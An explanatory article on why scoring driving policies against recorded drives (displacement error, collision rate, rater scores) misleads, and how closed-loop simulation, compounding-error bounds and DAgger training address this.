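# Why recorded driving data cannot measure how well a controller drives, and how closed-loop simulators are used instead

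## What has to be measured when a policy drives a car

A driving policy is the program in an automated car that takes in camera images and a few other signals and puts out either a planned path or commands for steering and speed. Evaluating a policy means finding out how well it drives, which *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) describes as driving "safely, comfortably, and in accordance with traffic rules". Engineers can put the policy into a real or simulated car and watch what happens, or they can record people driving and check how far the policy's outputs differ from what the human drivers did. Checking against recordings costs least, and researchers have done a great deal of it. However, steering a car changes what its cameras see next, while a recording stays the same whatever the policy puts out.

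### From camera images to a path

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) defines a policy as a function π_θ : O → A, where θ stands for the trained weights of a neural network. Each observation in O holds a camera image, a lidar scan (distances measured by laser), the car's speed and a navigation command such as "left". The command is needed because the same view of a junction calls for different steering on different routes. Each action in A is either a set of steering, throttle and brake values or a series of waypoints, which are positions for the car to pass through. With waypoints, a conventional controller works out the steering and the pedals. Most camera-based policies now output waypoints or a similar path, and researchers call such a policy a planner. One practical reason for preferring a path is that engineers can check it against road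 edges, obstacles and comfort limits, which is hard to do with a steering angle alone (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*).

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner built for a 2026 competition on top of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model already in use on the road. Its input is eight pairs of camera frames, 0.2 seconds apart. A vision network with 353 million parameters reduces each pair to 32 vectors of 512 numbers. A small add-on network combines these vectors with the route ahead and the speed, acceleration and recent positions of the ego vehicle (the car that the policy drives). A third network then outputs eight future poses, each a position and a heading, covering the next four seconds. The model also estimates where the vehicle in front is and how it is moving.

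Ordinary code takes over from there. It keeps the shape of the path and sets a target speed

v* = min(v_set, v_curve, v_lead),

where v_set comes from the plan and the current speed, v_lead is the limit that the vehicle in front imposes, and v_curve = √(a_lat/κ) is the speed at which a bend of curvature κ produces the highest sideways acceleration allowed, a_lat. A controller then steers and brakes to follow the result. The whole cycle repeats every 0.1 seconds. The policy needs 42 milliseconds of that on a single graphics card.

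The car drives only a small part of each plan. At 50 km/h it covers about 1.4 metres of a path some 55 metres long before the next plan replaces it. The controller also affects how the car drives. When Gao and colleagues passed the planned path straight to the controller, without the speed code in between, the car spun in 32 of 433 test scenes because the plan called for harder braking than the brakes could supply and the controller made up the difference by steering. A measure of the planned path alone would have missed those spins. The measurement has to cover the whole loop, in which the plan moves the car, the car carries the cameras to a new place, and the images from that place go into the next plan.

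### What a driving log contains

A log is a recording of a real drive. NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, a dataset released in 2026, is an example of what researchers now expect a log to contain. Each 20-second clip includes video from seven cameras, lidar scans, calibration data (the position and optics of each sensor), the motion of the ego vehicle, and 3D boxes around nearby objects. Software computed the motion and the boxes after the drive.

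Logs for planning research must also include lanes and traffic lights, because a planner has to obey them. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a dataset with hand-annotated maps of lanes, crosswalks and stop lines. The team inferred the state of the traffic lights from the traffic, assuming that a light is green if vehicles are moving through the intersection in its direction. The drivers followed known routes and were told to drive naturally and safely. The team left out night drives and heavy rain because these would have degraded the automatic labels. Logs like this therefore record competent driving in fairly good conditions.

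The datasets differ greatly in size. NVIDIA's full PhysicalAI collection, from which the NCore clips come, has about 1,700 hours of driving from 25 countries. nuPlan has 1,282 hours from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, but camera and lidar data for only 128 of them, because the complete sensor data fill more than 200 terabytes. nuScenes, an older dataset that planning papers still use, has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. *CROWD* (2026) lists its total as 5.56 hours.

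### One scene, run both ways

NVIDIA's guide to its Alpamayo models includes an example clip of a car passing a construction zone with traffic cones partly in its lane. The ten-billion-parameter model receives images from four cameras at four moments and returns a path, along with a sentence advising a nudge to the left for more clearance from the cones.

Suppose a policy plans a path that runs 30 centimetres closer to some cones than the one the human driver took. An open-loop test feeds the recorded images to the policy, compares the planned path with the recorded one, and gives an error of 30 centimetres. The next images also come from the human's car, which kept its distance, so the policy starts again from a safe position. Whatever it plans, the car in the recording gets past the cones. The defining feature of open-loop evaluation, also called offline evaluation, is that the policy's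 outputs never change what it sees next.

A closed-loop test needs a simulated version of the same place, which AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, builds from the log. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes the cycle that follows. The simulator tracks the ego vehicle's position and renders what virtual cameras there would see. The policy returns a path, a model of the vehicle's dynamics moves the car along it, and the simulator renders again from the new position. The 30 centimetres now persist, so the next images show the cones closer, and the policy either steers away from them or fails to. The evaluation is called closed-loop, or online, because each action affects the next input. Errors and corrections can both accumulate over many steps.

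A driving log records only one future from a given starting state, while a closed-loop simulator can produce several. In AlpaSim, NVIDIA started several runs from the same initial state and got visibly different drives, because the ego vehicle or the other road users moved differently each time.

In a closed-loop simulator, the ego vehicle's actions affect what happens to it next, but the other road users may not react to them. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares test set-ups by what controls the other road users and where the ego vehicle's images come from. In its own set-up, the simulator generates fresh images, but the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, which is called log replay or non-reactive traffic. In the construction zone, a van coming up in the left lane would carry on at its recorded speed even if the ego vehicle moved over in front of it, whereas a van in reactive traffic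 would brake. Karnchanachari and colleagues offer both kinds of traffic in nuPlan, where the reactive vehicles follow their lane and adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead.

### Why datasets worked for perception

These problems don't arise when a program only has to find pedestrians in pictures. Software scores the program by comparing the pedestrians it marks with the labels. Missing a pedestrian doesn't change the next picture, so a fixed set of labelled pictures is a fair test of detection, and any laboratory can repeat it exactly.

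Driving research developed around tests of this sort. KITTI, a set of benchmarks for detection, depth estimation and several other perception tasks, was recorded around the German city of Karlsruhe and released in 2012. It strongly shaped later data-driven work, according to *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026). The approach suited the cars of the time, which ran separate programs for perception, mapping and control. Codevilla and colleagues called evaluating each part separately extremely fruitful, but said it applies only to systems built from separate parts.

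End-to-end networks, which go directly from images to a control command or a path, have no separate components to score. But a car with a camera and a steering-wheel sensor yields thousands of pictures, each paired with the angle the driver chose, and that angle looks like a label. The Berkeley DeepDrive Video dataset, available in 2018, held 10,000 hours of driving. Researchers trained networks to predict the driver's action and reported the average prediction error on held-back drives, as in other vision tasks. This was convenient and let them compare models without a car.

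Codevilla and colleagues objected that driving is "inherently active". A wrong steering angle moves the car, so the next image in the dataset is no longer the one the car would see. A recorded path is also a weaker label than one marking whether a pedestrian is in an image, which has a single right answer. Guan and colleagues point out that the path is one driver's way through one situation, and other paths may have been as good.

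### Four ways to test a policy

Between the recording and the road, researchers have developed two kinds of simulation, which makes four means of testing in all.

| Means | What happens | Cost | Risk | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring on logs | The policy plans at recorded moments; software measures the distance to the human's path | Running the policy once over stored data | None | How closely does the policy imitate a human in situations the human met? |
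| Short simulation from logs | The policy plans once; software carries out the plan for a few seconds | Little more, but needs maps and object tracks | None | Would this one plan hit something, leave the road or get stuck? |
| Full closed-loop simulation | The simulator renders new images after every step | Computing time for every step of every drive | None to people | Can the policy complete a drive and recover from its own mistakes? |
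| Road test | The policy drives a real car in traffic | Vehicles, staff and time | Injury and damage | How does the complete car behave in the real world? |

Short simulation is the newest compromise, and its best-known version is the NAVSIM benchmark. Its PDM Score rates the simulated plan for collisions, road limits, progress and comfort. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) reports that the first NAVSIM competition, in 2024, drew 143 teams and 463 submissions, which gives an idea of how accessible the method is. However, the policy receives no input showing what its plan led to, and the surrounding traffic does not react, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the original NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation with a simulated score, which seems right.

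Full closed-loop simulation takes far more computation. In *FlashDrive* (2026), one step in AlpaSim took 1,150 milliseconds with a large driving model and 463 with a faster version of it. A 20-second scene with ten plans a second has 200 steps, which take nearly four minutes at the slower speed, so running a thousand scenes one after another would take more than two and a half days. Running many scenes in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The rules of NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) allow each team three official submissions a month, and the organisers warned that their final, larger set of scenes could take almost ten times as long to run.

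Closed-loop tests can rank planners differently from tests on recorded data. Gao and colleagues compared several planners on NAVSIM and on 433 closed-loop scenes in AlpaSim, where a drive scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed too far from its route. A planner called DrivoR had the highest PDM Score on NAVSIM, 93.7 out of 100, but in closed loop it averaged 0.349 out of 1 and scored zero in half the scenes. Their own policy scored 88.5 on NAVSIM and 0.907 in AlpaSim. Its lead in AlpaSim is partly due to training, since Gao and colleagues had trained it there on other scenes and used these 433 to choose its final version, while DrivoR had never trained on the dataset the scenes came from. Even so, nobody would have predicted from DrivoR's NAVSIM score that it would fail in half the closed-loop scenes.

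Only road tests involve real sensors, real tyres and other drivers with their own intentions. But most researchers can't afford them, and a bad policy can hurt someone. To check their findings outside a simulator, Aich and colleagues settled for a large remote-controlled car with a camera and a small computer, which they drove on sidewalks with pedestrians crossing.

Serious accidents are rare, so a company's fleet must drive a very long way before the absence of accidents is much evidence of safety. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) recounts that Kalra and Paddock estimated this distance and concluded that demonstrating reliability by road driving alone is impractical.

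Road testing becomes a problem much sooner in everyday development. A team that changes its policy several times a week wants to know whether each change helped. Gao and colleagues used 34 evaluations of intermediate versions just to estimate how large a difference in score had to be before they could trust it. At 433 scenes each, that was about 14,700 simulated drives, and every version began each scene with the car in the same place and the same traffic around it. Traffic on a real road is different every time, so a difference between two versions may come from the traffic instead of the policy.

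## Scoring a policy against a recorded drive

In an open-loop test, the policy plans a path from the inputs logged at one recorded moment. Software then measures the distance from each waypoint to where the human driver was at the time planned for that waypoint. The test repeats this for thousands of recorded moments and averages the results. On nuScenes, a plan normally covers three seconds with a waypoint every half second, so each comparison involves six points.

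Moments in the last three seconds of a nuScenes scene have no complete human path to compare a policy's planned path with. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues left these moments out, which reduced the evaluation samples from 6,019 to 5,119. They also found that the training and test data for an earlier planner, ST-P3, filled the missing positions with positions from other scenes, so some of the reference paths were wrong.

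### Distance and collisions

If p_t is the human's position at time point t, q_t the planned position and T the number of points, the two standard measures are

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖q_t − p_t‖

FDE = ‖q_T − p_T‖

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all the points, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last point.

Most papers on nuScenes report "L2 error" at one, two and three seconds, but they don't all compute it the same way. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) points out that the official code of ST-P3 and of VAD, a later planner, computes both L2 error and collision rate differently from the code of UniAD, another widely cited planner. For the three-second L2 error, ST-P3 and VAD average the error over all waypoints up to three seconds, while UniAD uses only the error at three seconds.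 Errors usually grow along the path, so averaging gives a smaller figure for the same plan.

Displacement errors don't account for other road users, so most papers add a collision rate. The software places a box the size of the ego vehicle at each planned waypoint and checks whether it overlaps the box of any recorded vehicle or pedestrian at that time. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that the usual code runs this check on a grid of half-metre squares. The grid is so coarse that the human driver's recorded path counts as a collision in about 2% of samples, although the driver hit nothing.

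Li and colleagues found two more faults. The usual code keeps the ego vehicle's box pointing in its starting direction, which gives wrong results in turns. It also divides the number of colliding waypoints by the number of all waypoints, so waypoints after a crash can still count as collision-free. Their version turns the box along the path, uses 10-centimetre squares and counts a plan as a collision if any waypoint collides.

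Even a correctly computed collision rate can improve while the driving gets worse. UniAD has an optional last step that pushes the planned path away from other road users. Li and colleagues found that this step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the share of plans that crossed the edge of the road from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### How a swerve can beat a safe plan

In September 2026, KE:SAI published an example in which ADE ranks two plans in the wrong order. The recorded car drives at 100 km/h. One plan stays in the lane but drives at 70 km/h, and the other keeps the speed and swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road. The slower plan has an ADE of 18.75 metres, and the swerving plan has an ADE of 0.90 metres.

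The difference in speed is 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, so the slower car falls another 8.33 metres behind the recording every second. Suppose the plan has a waypoint every half second up to four seconds, as plans on NAVSIM do. The slower car is then 4.17 metres behind at the first waypoint and 33.3 metres behind at the last, so its FDE is 33.3 metres. The eight waypoints are 2.25 seconds ahead on average, so its average error is 8.33 × 2.25 = 18.75 metres. The swerving car stays level with the recording and is never more than 1.8 metres to the side of it, so its average error is at most 1.8 metres.

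ADE treats a metre of error along the road and a metre across it as equally bad. Being 18 metres further back in the same lane is usually harmless, while being 1.8 metres to the side can put a car on the verge or in oncoming traffic. Both plans also start from exactly where the human was, so the comparison leaves out the errors that build up once a policy has driven itself somewhere the human never went.

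### One recording, several safe answers

In KE:SAI's example, driving at 70 km/h was safe, but the log contains only the drive at 100 km/h. Aich and colleagues describe a car on a freeway that could merge left or right. Both manoeuvres can have the same L2 error, although one may hit a car in the next lane.

A policy can score better by planning something no driver would do. Suppose that half of the recorded drivers at a fork go left and half go right, and that the branches are 10 metres apart after three seconds. A policy that always goes left is exactly right half the time and 10 metres off the other half, so its average FDE is 5 metres. A policy that heads for the barrier between the branches is always 5 metres off, so its average is the same. If the training loss squares the distance, heading for the barrier has the lower average loss, 25 against 50. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day*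 (2026) describes this effect in training, where a network that learns by regression averages several correct paths into one that runs between the lanes. KE:SAI therefore trains its planner with a method that can learn all the paths and pick one when it drives.

A navigation command specifies which branch to take, but not how fast to go, when to change lanes or on which side to pass an obstacle.

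### Uneventful driving dominates the average

Most recorded driving is uneventful. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo searched 6.39 million miles of its logs for difficult situations, such as cyclists losing control or debris on the road. Automatic rules kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept some 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. If a policy planned a path 10 metres off in exactly those moments and drove perfectly otherwise, its mistakes would raise the average error in a random sample of the logs by 3 millimetres.

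Averages can also hide results in much more ordinary situations, such as turns. On nuScenes, Li and colleagues trained one of their planners with an extra task, recognising the lanes and road edges around the car. Its average L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres and its overall collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%, so the planner looked worse. In turns, however, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. This improvement had little effect on the overall rate because turns make up only 13% of the evaluation samples.

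### Planning without looking at the road

A car that is going straight at a steady speed will probably still be doing so three seconds later. Li and colleagues classed 73.9% of the nuScenes data as straight driving, and the navigation command is to go straight in 87% of the evaluation samples. A policy can therefore score well by extrapolating from the car's own motion.

Zhai and colleagues at Baidu tested AD-MLP, a network with no camera or lidar input. It receives 21 numbers giving the car's position and heading at four past moments, its velocity and acceleration (including how fast it is turning), and the navigation command. Three small layers turn these into six future poses. AD-MLP's average L2 error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD, which used cameras as well as the car's motion. AD-MLP had more collisions, 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819.

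They also added the inputs one at a time. With only the past positions, the error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, adding velocity to 0.35, and adding the command to 0.29. The command helps partly because it contains information about the path to be predicted. It is "left" or "right" if the human's car moved more than two metres to that side within the next three seconds.

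Li and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, objected to giving the planner past positions, because these came from a human driver and on the road would depend on the planner's own driving. They removed this input and called the resulting planner Ego-MLP. It receives only the ego status, meaning the car's velocity, acceleration and heading, plus the command. They also tested a rule that continues straight at the current speed, and scored every method with the same code.

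| Planner | Camera images | Car's own speed and motion as input | Average L2 error | Collision rate | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight at current speed | None | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | None | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
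| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD | Blank | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

A policy that goes straight has a lower L2 error than both camera-based planners when they aren't given the car's speed. When they are, they only match Ego-MLP. The last row shows VAD with blank images as its camera input. It could no longer detect anything, yet its planning error rose by only nine centimetres. When Li and colleagues kept the camera images and halved the speed input, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

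The paper added the right-hand column, which measures how often a planned path crosses a road edge. On this measure, UniAD does better than Ego-MLP with or without the car's speed, and VAD does better when it has both the speed and working cameras. One weakness of the measure is that a planner that treats the car as stationary plans no movement, so it rarely crosses a road edge.

Neither team concluded that cars can drive without cameras. Zhai and colleagues called their model an "impractical toy" and expected planners that perceive the road to perform better eventually. They argued that nuScenes scores could not be used to distinguish their model from those planners. Li and colleagues answered their title's question with "yes and no", and argued that better datasets and metrics mattered more than setting new records on nuScenes. They doubted that removing the ego status from every planner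 would make the benchmark reliable.

To counter this shortcut, NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a constant-speed plan can solve, in addition to replacing displacement error with a short simulation. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) reports that a subtler version of the shortcut remains. The researchers replaced DrivoR's camera input with information stored from earlier drives at the same place, so the planner had information about the road but none about current traffic. It still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, close to its 93.7 with cameras. In many of the scenes where it stopped correctly, the recorded car was already braking when the test began, and the planner continued braking.

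### The copycat problem

The same shortcut can spoil a policy during training. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a car waiting at a red light. The human driver brakes until the light turns green, then presses the accelerator. A policy that repeats the previous action would never set off on the road, yet it predicts every step of the recording correctly except the one where the light changes. In a 40-second recording with ten actions a second, it gets 399 out of 400 right.

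They named this the copycat problem and expected it when consecutive actions are very similar and the policy can work out the previous action from its inputs, for instance by comparing two camera frames. To test for it, they trained policies on demonstrations of six simulated robot tasks and measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the policies' actions were more predictable than the expert's. In one task, the error in predicting the policy's actions was about an eighth of the error in predicting the expert's. A simulated walker fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some policies trained to make a robot run never started moving.

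*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving a policy more information can make it perform worse. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an example in driving, which it calls the inertia problem. A stationary car in the training data nearly always stays stationary for the next moment, so the policy learns to stay stopped because it is already stopped.

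Open-loop scores are particularly bad at detecting policies that copy the previous action. Wen and colleagues point out that policies given more past frames predict held-out human actions better but perform worse when they are in control. A developer who chose the version with the lowest error on logs would therefore choose a policy that copies the previous action.

Developers mostly fight the problem by making the shortcut harder to use. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a method that hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) gives the planner a separate branch that decides from the surroundings alone. In November 2026 KE:SAI still listed the problem among the main difficulties in training a driving policy. A car with this problem holds its speed and brakes too late when the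 vehicle in front slows down. KE:SAI's policy first learns to recognise the road and other vehicles, and receives the car's speed only in the next stage of training.

### What the scores are still good for

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends open-loop tests for measuring how well a model fits recorded paths or human preferences, and as an auxiliary indicator of driving quality. A large rise in open-loop error can also reveal a serious fault. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images and no ego status, its error rose from 1.25 to 4.33 metres. Without the ego-status shortcut, losing the cameras did affect the score. Differences of a few centimetres between good planners, however, mean very little.

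Researchers still report such differences. *Scene-Adaptive Readout and Decoding in Diffusion Driving VLAs* (November 2026) gives L2 errors on nuScenes at one, two and three seconds, and its method lowers an existing planner's average from 0.32 to 0.29 metres. Its table repeats the numbers that Li and colleagues measured for UniAD and VAD, so Ego-MLP's 0.35 can be compared with them. The new average is six centimetres lower than Ego-MLP's, which came from a network without cameras three years earlier.

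### Asking people to grade the plans

Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving replaces the single recorded path with three graded ones. Raters first find the earliest moment when the critical event is visible and the recorded car has begun to react. A program then proposes up to 64 paths from that moment and sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes. The raters pick three different paths, at least one of them good, from a selection of usually fewer than 12. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or poor progress, and can deduct more when several faults coincide. The best of the three always scores at least 6.

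The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) depends on how close the policy's plan comes to one of these paths. For a path with grade s, the plan earns

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0), where m = max(Δ_long/τ_long, Δ_lat/τ_lat).

Δ_long is the distance between plan and path along the direction of travel, and Δ_lat is the distance across it. The tolerances τ are 4 metres along and 1 metre across at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. They shrink at low speeds, reaching half these values below 1.4 metres per second. A plan within the tolerance earns the full grade, and beyond it the points drop quickly. The score is the best result among the three paths, averaged over the three- and five-second values, with a minimum of 4.

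Suppose that, for KE:SAI's two plans, the raters gave 10 points to the path at 100 km/h and graded no other path near either plan. The slower car is 25 metres behind after three seconds, far outside the tolerance, and gets the minimum of 4. If the swerving car is 1.8 metres to the side from three seconds on, it earns 1.6 points at three seconds and the full 10 at five seconds, so it still scores higher, with an average of 5.8. The order reverses only if the raters also graded a slower path highly, which is likely in practice because they choose from candidates with different speeds. RFS therefore solves the problem of having a single right answer only to the extent that the three graded paths cover the sensible options. It is still a distance measure and does not check for collisions or road edges.

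The chosen moment also comes after the recorded car has begun to brake or steer. The policy receives four seconds of past motion, so its input may again reveal the start of the right manoeuvre.

Still, RFS measures something that ADE doesn't. Xu and colleagues compared 19 submissions and found only a mild relationship between the two. WayNet had one of the best ADEs, 2.8 metres, but a lower RFS than most. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) lists a larger five-second ADE for the planner HMVLM than for AutoVLA, 3.07 metres against 2.96, but a higher RFS, 7.74 against 7.56.

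By late 2026 the top scores were close here too. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports 8.135 on the hidden test set, the best published result in its comparison, where the next best is 8.079. *SWIFT* (2026) reports 8.005, with ADEs of 1.21 metres at three seconds and 2.60 at five. The official score is the plain average over 11 kinds of situation, such as construction zones and cut-ins, so rare kinds count as much as common ones.

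Developers now train on RFS too. The second-placed planner, *DriveMA* (2026), used it as the reward in the last stage of training, on the 479 validation scenes whose grades Waymo has published. Xu and colleagues recommend using the evaluation score as the reward, and credit this for much of the gain in Poutine, an earlier planner. A rising RFS may therefore partly reflect policies learning what Waymo's raters like. The raters' paths for the 1,505 test scenes remain secret, so policies cannot memorize them.

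## Why small errors grow once the policy is driving

Suppose a car travels down a straight lane at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the policy misjudges the direction of the lane by half a degree. The car moves sideways by 20 × sin 0.5° = 0.17 metres every second. In a log test, each plan starts on the human driver's path and ends 0.52 metres to the side of it after three seconds. The average error over six waypoints is 0.31 metres, which would be a good result on nuScenes. The next recorded frame puts the car back on the human's path, so the error at the end of each plan stays at about half a metre, however long the recording is.

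On a real road, nothing resets the car's position after an error. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it touches the line after about 4.6 seconds if the error goes uncorrected.

Whether the drift is corrected depends on what the policy does once the car is off-centre. A policy that misjudges the lane's direction by half a degree and only tries to drive parallel to it will cross the line. Another policy with the same error might aim for a point in the middle of the lane 40 metres ahead. It steers back harder as the car drifts, and the drift stops 0.35 metres from the centre, where the correction cancels the error. Both policies plan the same path from the middle of the lane, so they get the same score on recordings of a well-centred car. Only frames from a car drifting out of its lane would distinguish them, and the log has few of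 those.

Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the log and those the policy's own driving creates. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls it covariate shift and describes how small errors carry a robot into states that are rare in the demonstrations.

The policy can drift from the human's drive in time as well as in position. Gao and colleagues examined 35 simulated collisions of their finished policy for which they knew when the human driver had reached the same place. In 31 of them, the policy was ahead of the human, by a median of two seconds, which is long enough for different cars to be crossing the junction.

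### How fast mistakes can add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated the result. A drive has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, depending on the situation and the action. J(π) is the expected total cost when the policy π drives, and J(π*) is the cost when the expert drives. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. This is the kind of error that a log test measures. Then

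J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

As long as the policy has matched the expert at every step, it is in situations the expert could have met, where its error rate is ε on average. The probability of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After a mistake, the car may be somewhere the log doesn't cover. The theorem assumes nothing about how the policy behaves there, so every remaining step may add the maximum loss of 1. A mistake thus adds at most T to the total loss, and the expected added loss is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

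The table below assumes ten decisions a second and a constant ε of 0.001, which means the policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time.

| Driving time | Steps | Bad steps if each mistake stays isolated | Bad steps if each mistake takes ten steps to put right | Bad steps if every step after the first mistake is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 20 seconds | 200 | 0.2 | 2 | 18.8 |
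| 1 minute | 600 | 0.6 | 6 | 149 |
| 2 minutes | 1,200 | 1.2 | 12 | 502 |

In the last column, doubling the length of the drive from 10 to 20 seconds nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. A log test would give the same ε for all three columns.

For a one-minute drive, the bound is even higher, at 360 steps, because ε is an average over the drive and all the mistakes could fall on the first step. An average of 0.001 over 600 steps allows a 0.6 probability of a mistake on that step, and 0.6 × 600 = 360. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem that reaches the bound, so tightening it requires further assumptions.

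Errors in driving usually grow less than in the worst case, because a car slightly off its path can return to it. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a single-author report, describes a policy trained only on expert driving that left its lane in the simulator, steered back and continued along its route. The report does not count how often the policy recovered, so it proposes a test that starts the car up to three metres to the side and up to 30 degrees off. The car recovers if it gets within half a metre and five degrees of the lane within five seconds, stays there for a second and hits nothing. The results would indicate which column of the table a policy is closer to.

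### Training on the situations the policy causes

Ross and colleagues also proved a bound that grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. It applies to a policy whose error rate is ε in the situations that the policy itself brings about. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The proof uses a series of drives. In the first, the expert drives throughout. In the next, the policy takes one step before the expert takes over, then two steps, and so on until the policy drives the whole way. Each additional step by the policy adds cost only if the policy chooses a different action from the expert, and then it adds at most u, so T steps add at most uTε.

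The value of u depends on the situation. On an empty road, the expert could undo a small steering error within a second or two, so u is about 10 or 20 steps. Beside a lorry, the same error may cause a crash that ruins the rest of the drive. In that case, u is close to T, and the bound is no better than the quadratic one.

A log test can't measure this ε, and training on logs doesn't directly reduce it. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

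1. The expert drives, and the developer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives, and the developer records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The developer adds the labelled situations to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything and returns to step 2.

Under some assumptions about the training loss, and with roughly as many rounds as the drive has steps, at least one of the policies has an error rate in the situations its own driving leads to that is close to the lowest any single policy could achieve on all the data collected.

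One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A human supplied the steering, and a linear controller learned to steer from images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Training on more of the human's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were all very similar and contained little about how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15. A second test used Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A controller trained only on the program's play often got stuck against obstacles, a position the expert was never in.

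In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, made a similar comparison with a policy for real cars. They trained one policy on recorded drives and two in closed loop, in simulators built from such drives. They then ran all three in MetaDrive, a separate simulator, from starting positions slightly off course.

| Training | Average path error on held-back recordings | Settled in the lane | Completed a lane change |
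|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Simulator that shifts recorded images | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Simulator that generates images | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The policy with the lowest error on recordings drove by far the worst. The tests cover only steering in fairly simple scenes. But Goff and colleagues also put both simulator-trained policies into openpilot. Over about two months, 500 users drove with them and had the system switched on for around half the distance.

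Labelling data for DAgger is awkward with a real car, because someone would have to let a half-trained policy get into dangerous situations on the road, and a driver who isn't steering would have to say what they would have done. Gao and colleagues moved both tasks into the AlpaSim simulator. Their policy drove through reconstructed scenes, and a program with access to the map computed a path back to the route from most of the states the policy reached. The path had to return the car within two to three seconds without too much sideways acceleration. The program gave no path when the car was more than five metres or 60 degrees off the route.

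Five rounds of DAgger raised the average score from about 0.77 to 0.91, with most of the gain in the first two. The number of test scenes in which the policy left the road or the route fell from 56 to 16, out of 433. Front collisions stayed at 15 scenes because the program never taught the policy to brake, and DAgger can only correct errors for which the expert provides a better action. More training on human logs was no substitute. In one trial it gave the lowest path error among comparable versions, but 18 more scenes ended with an at-fault collision or the car off the road.

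### Steering is never exactly right

In the T²ε theorem, an action either matches the expert's or doesn't. This works for a game with four buttons, but a steering angle is almost never identical to the human's, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. In driving, the size of the difference matters, and so does what the policy does next.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and predictable and the physical system would settle down by itself after a disturbance. The result holds for any training method that uses only expert demonstrations and produces a similarly smooth, predictable policy. If the system doesn't settle down by itself, exponential growth can be unavoidable whatever form the policy takes.

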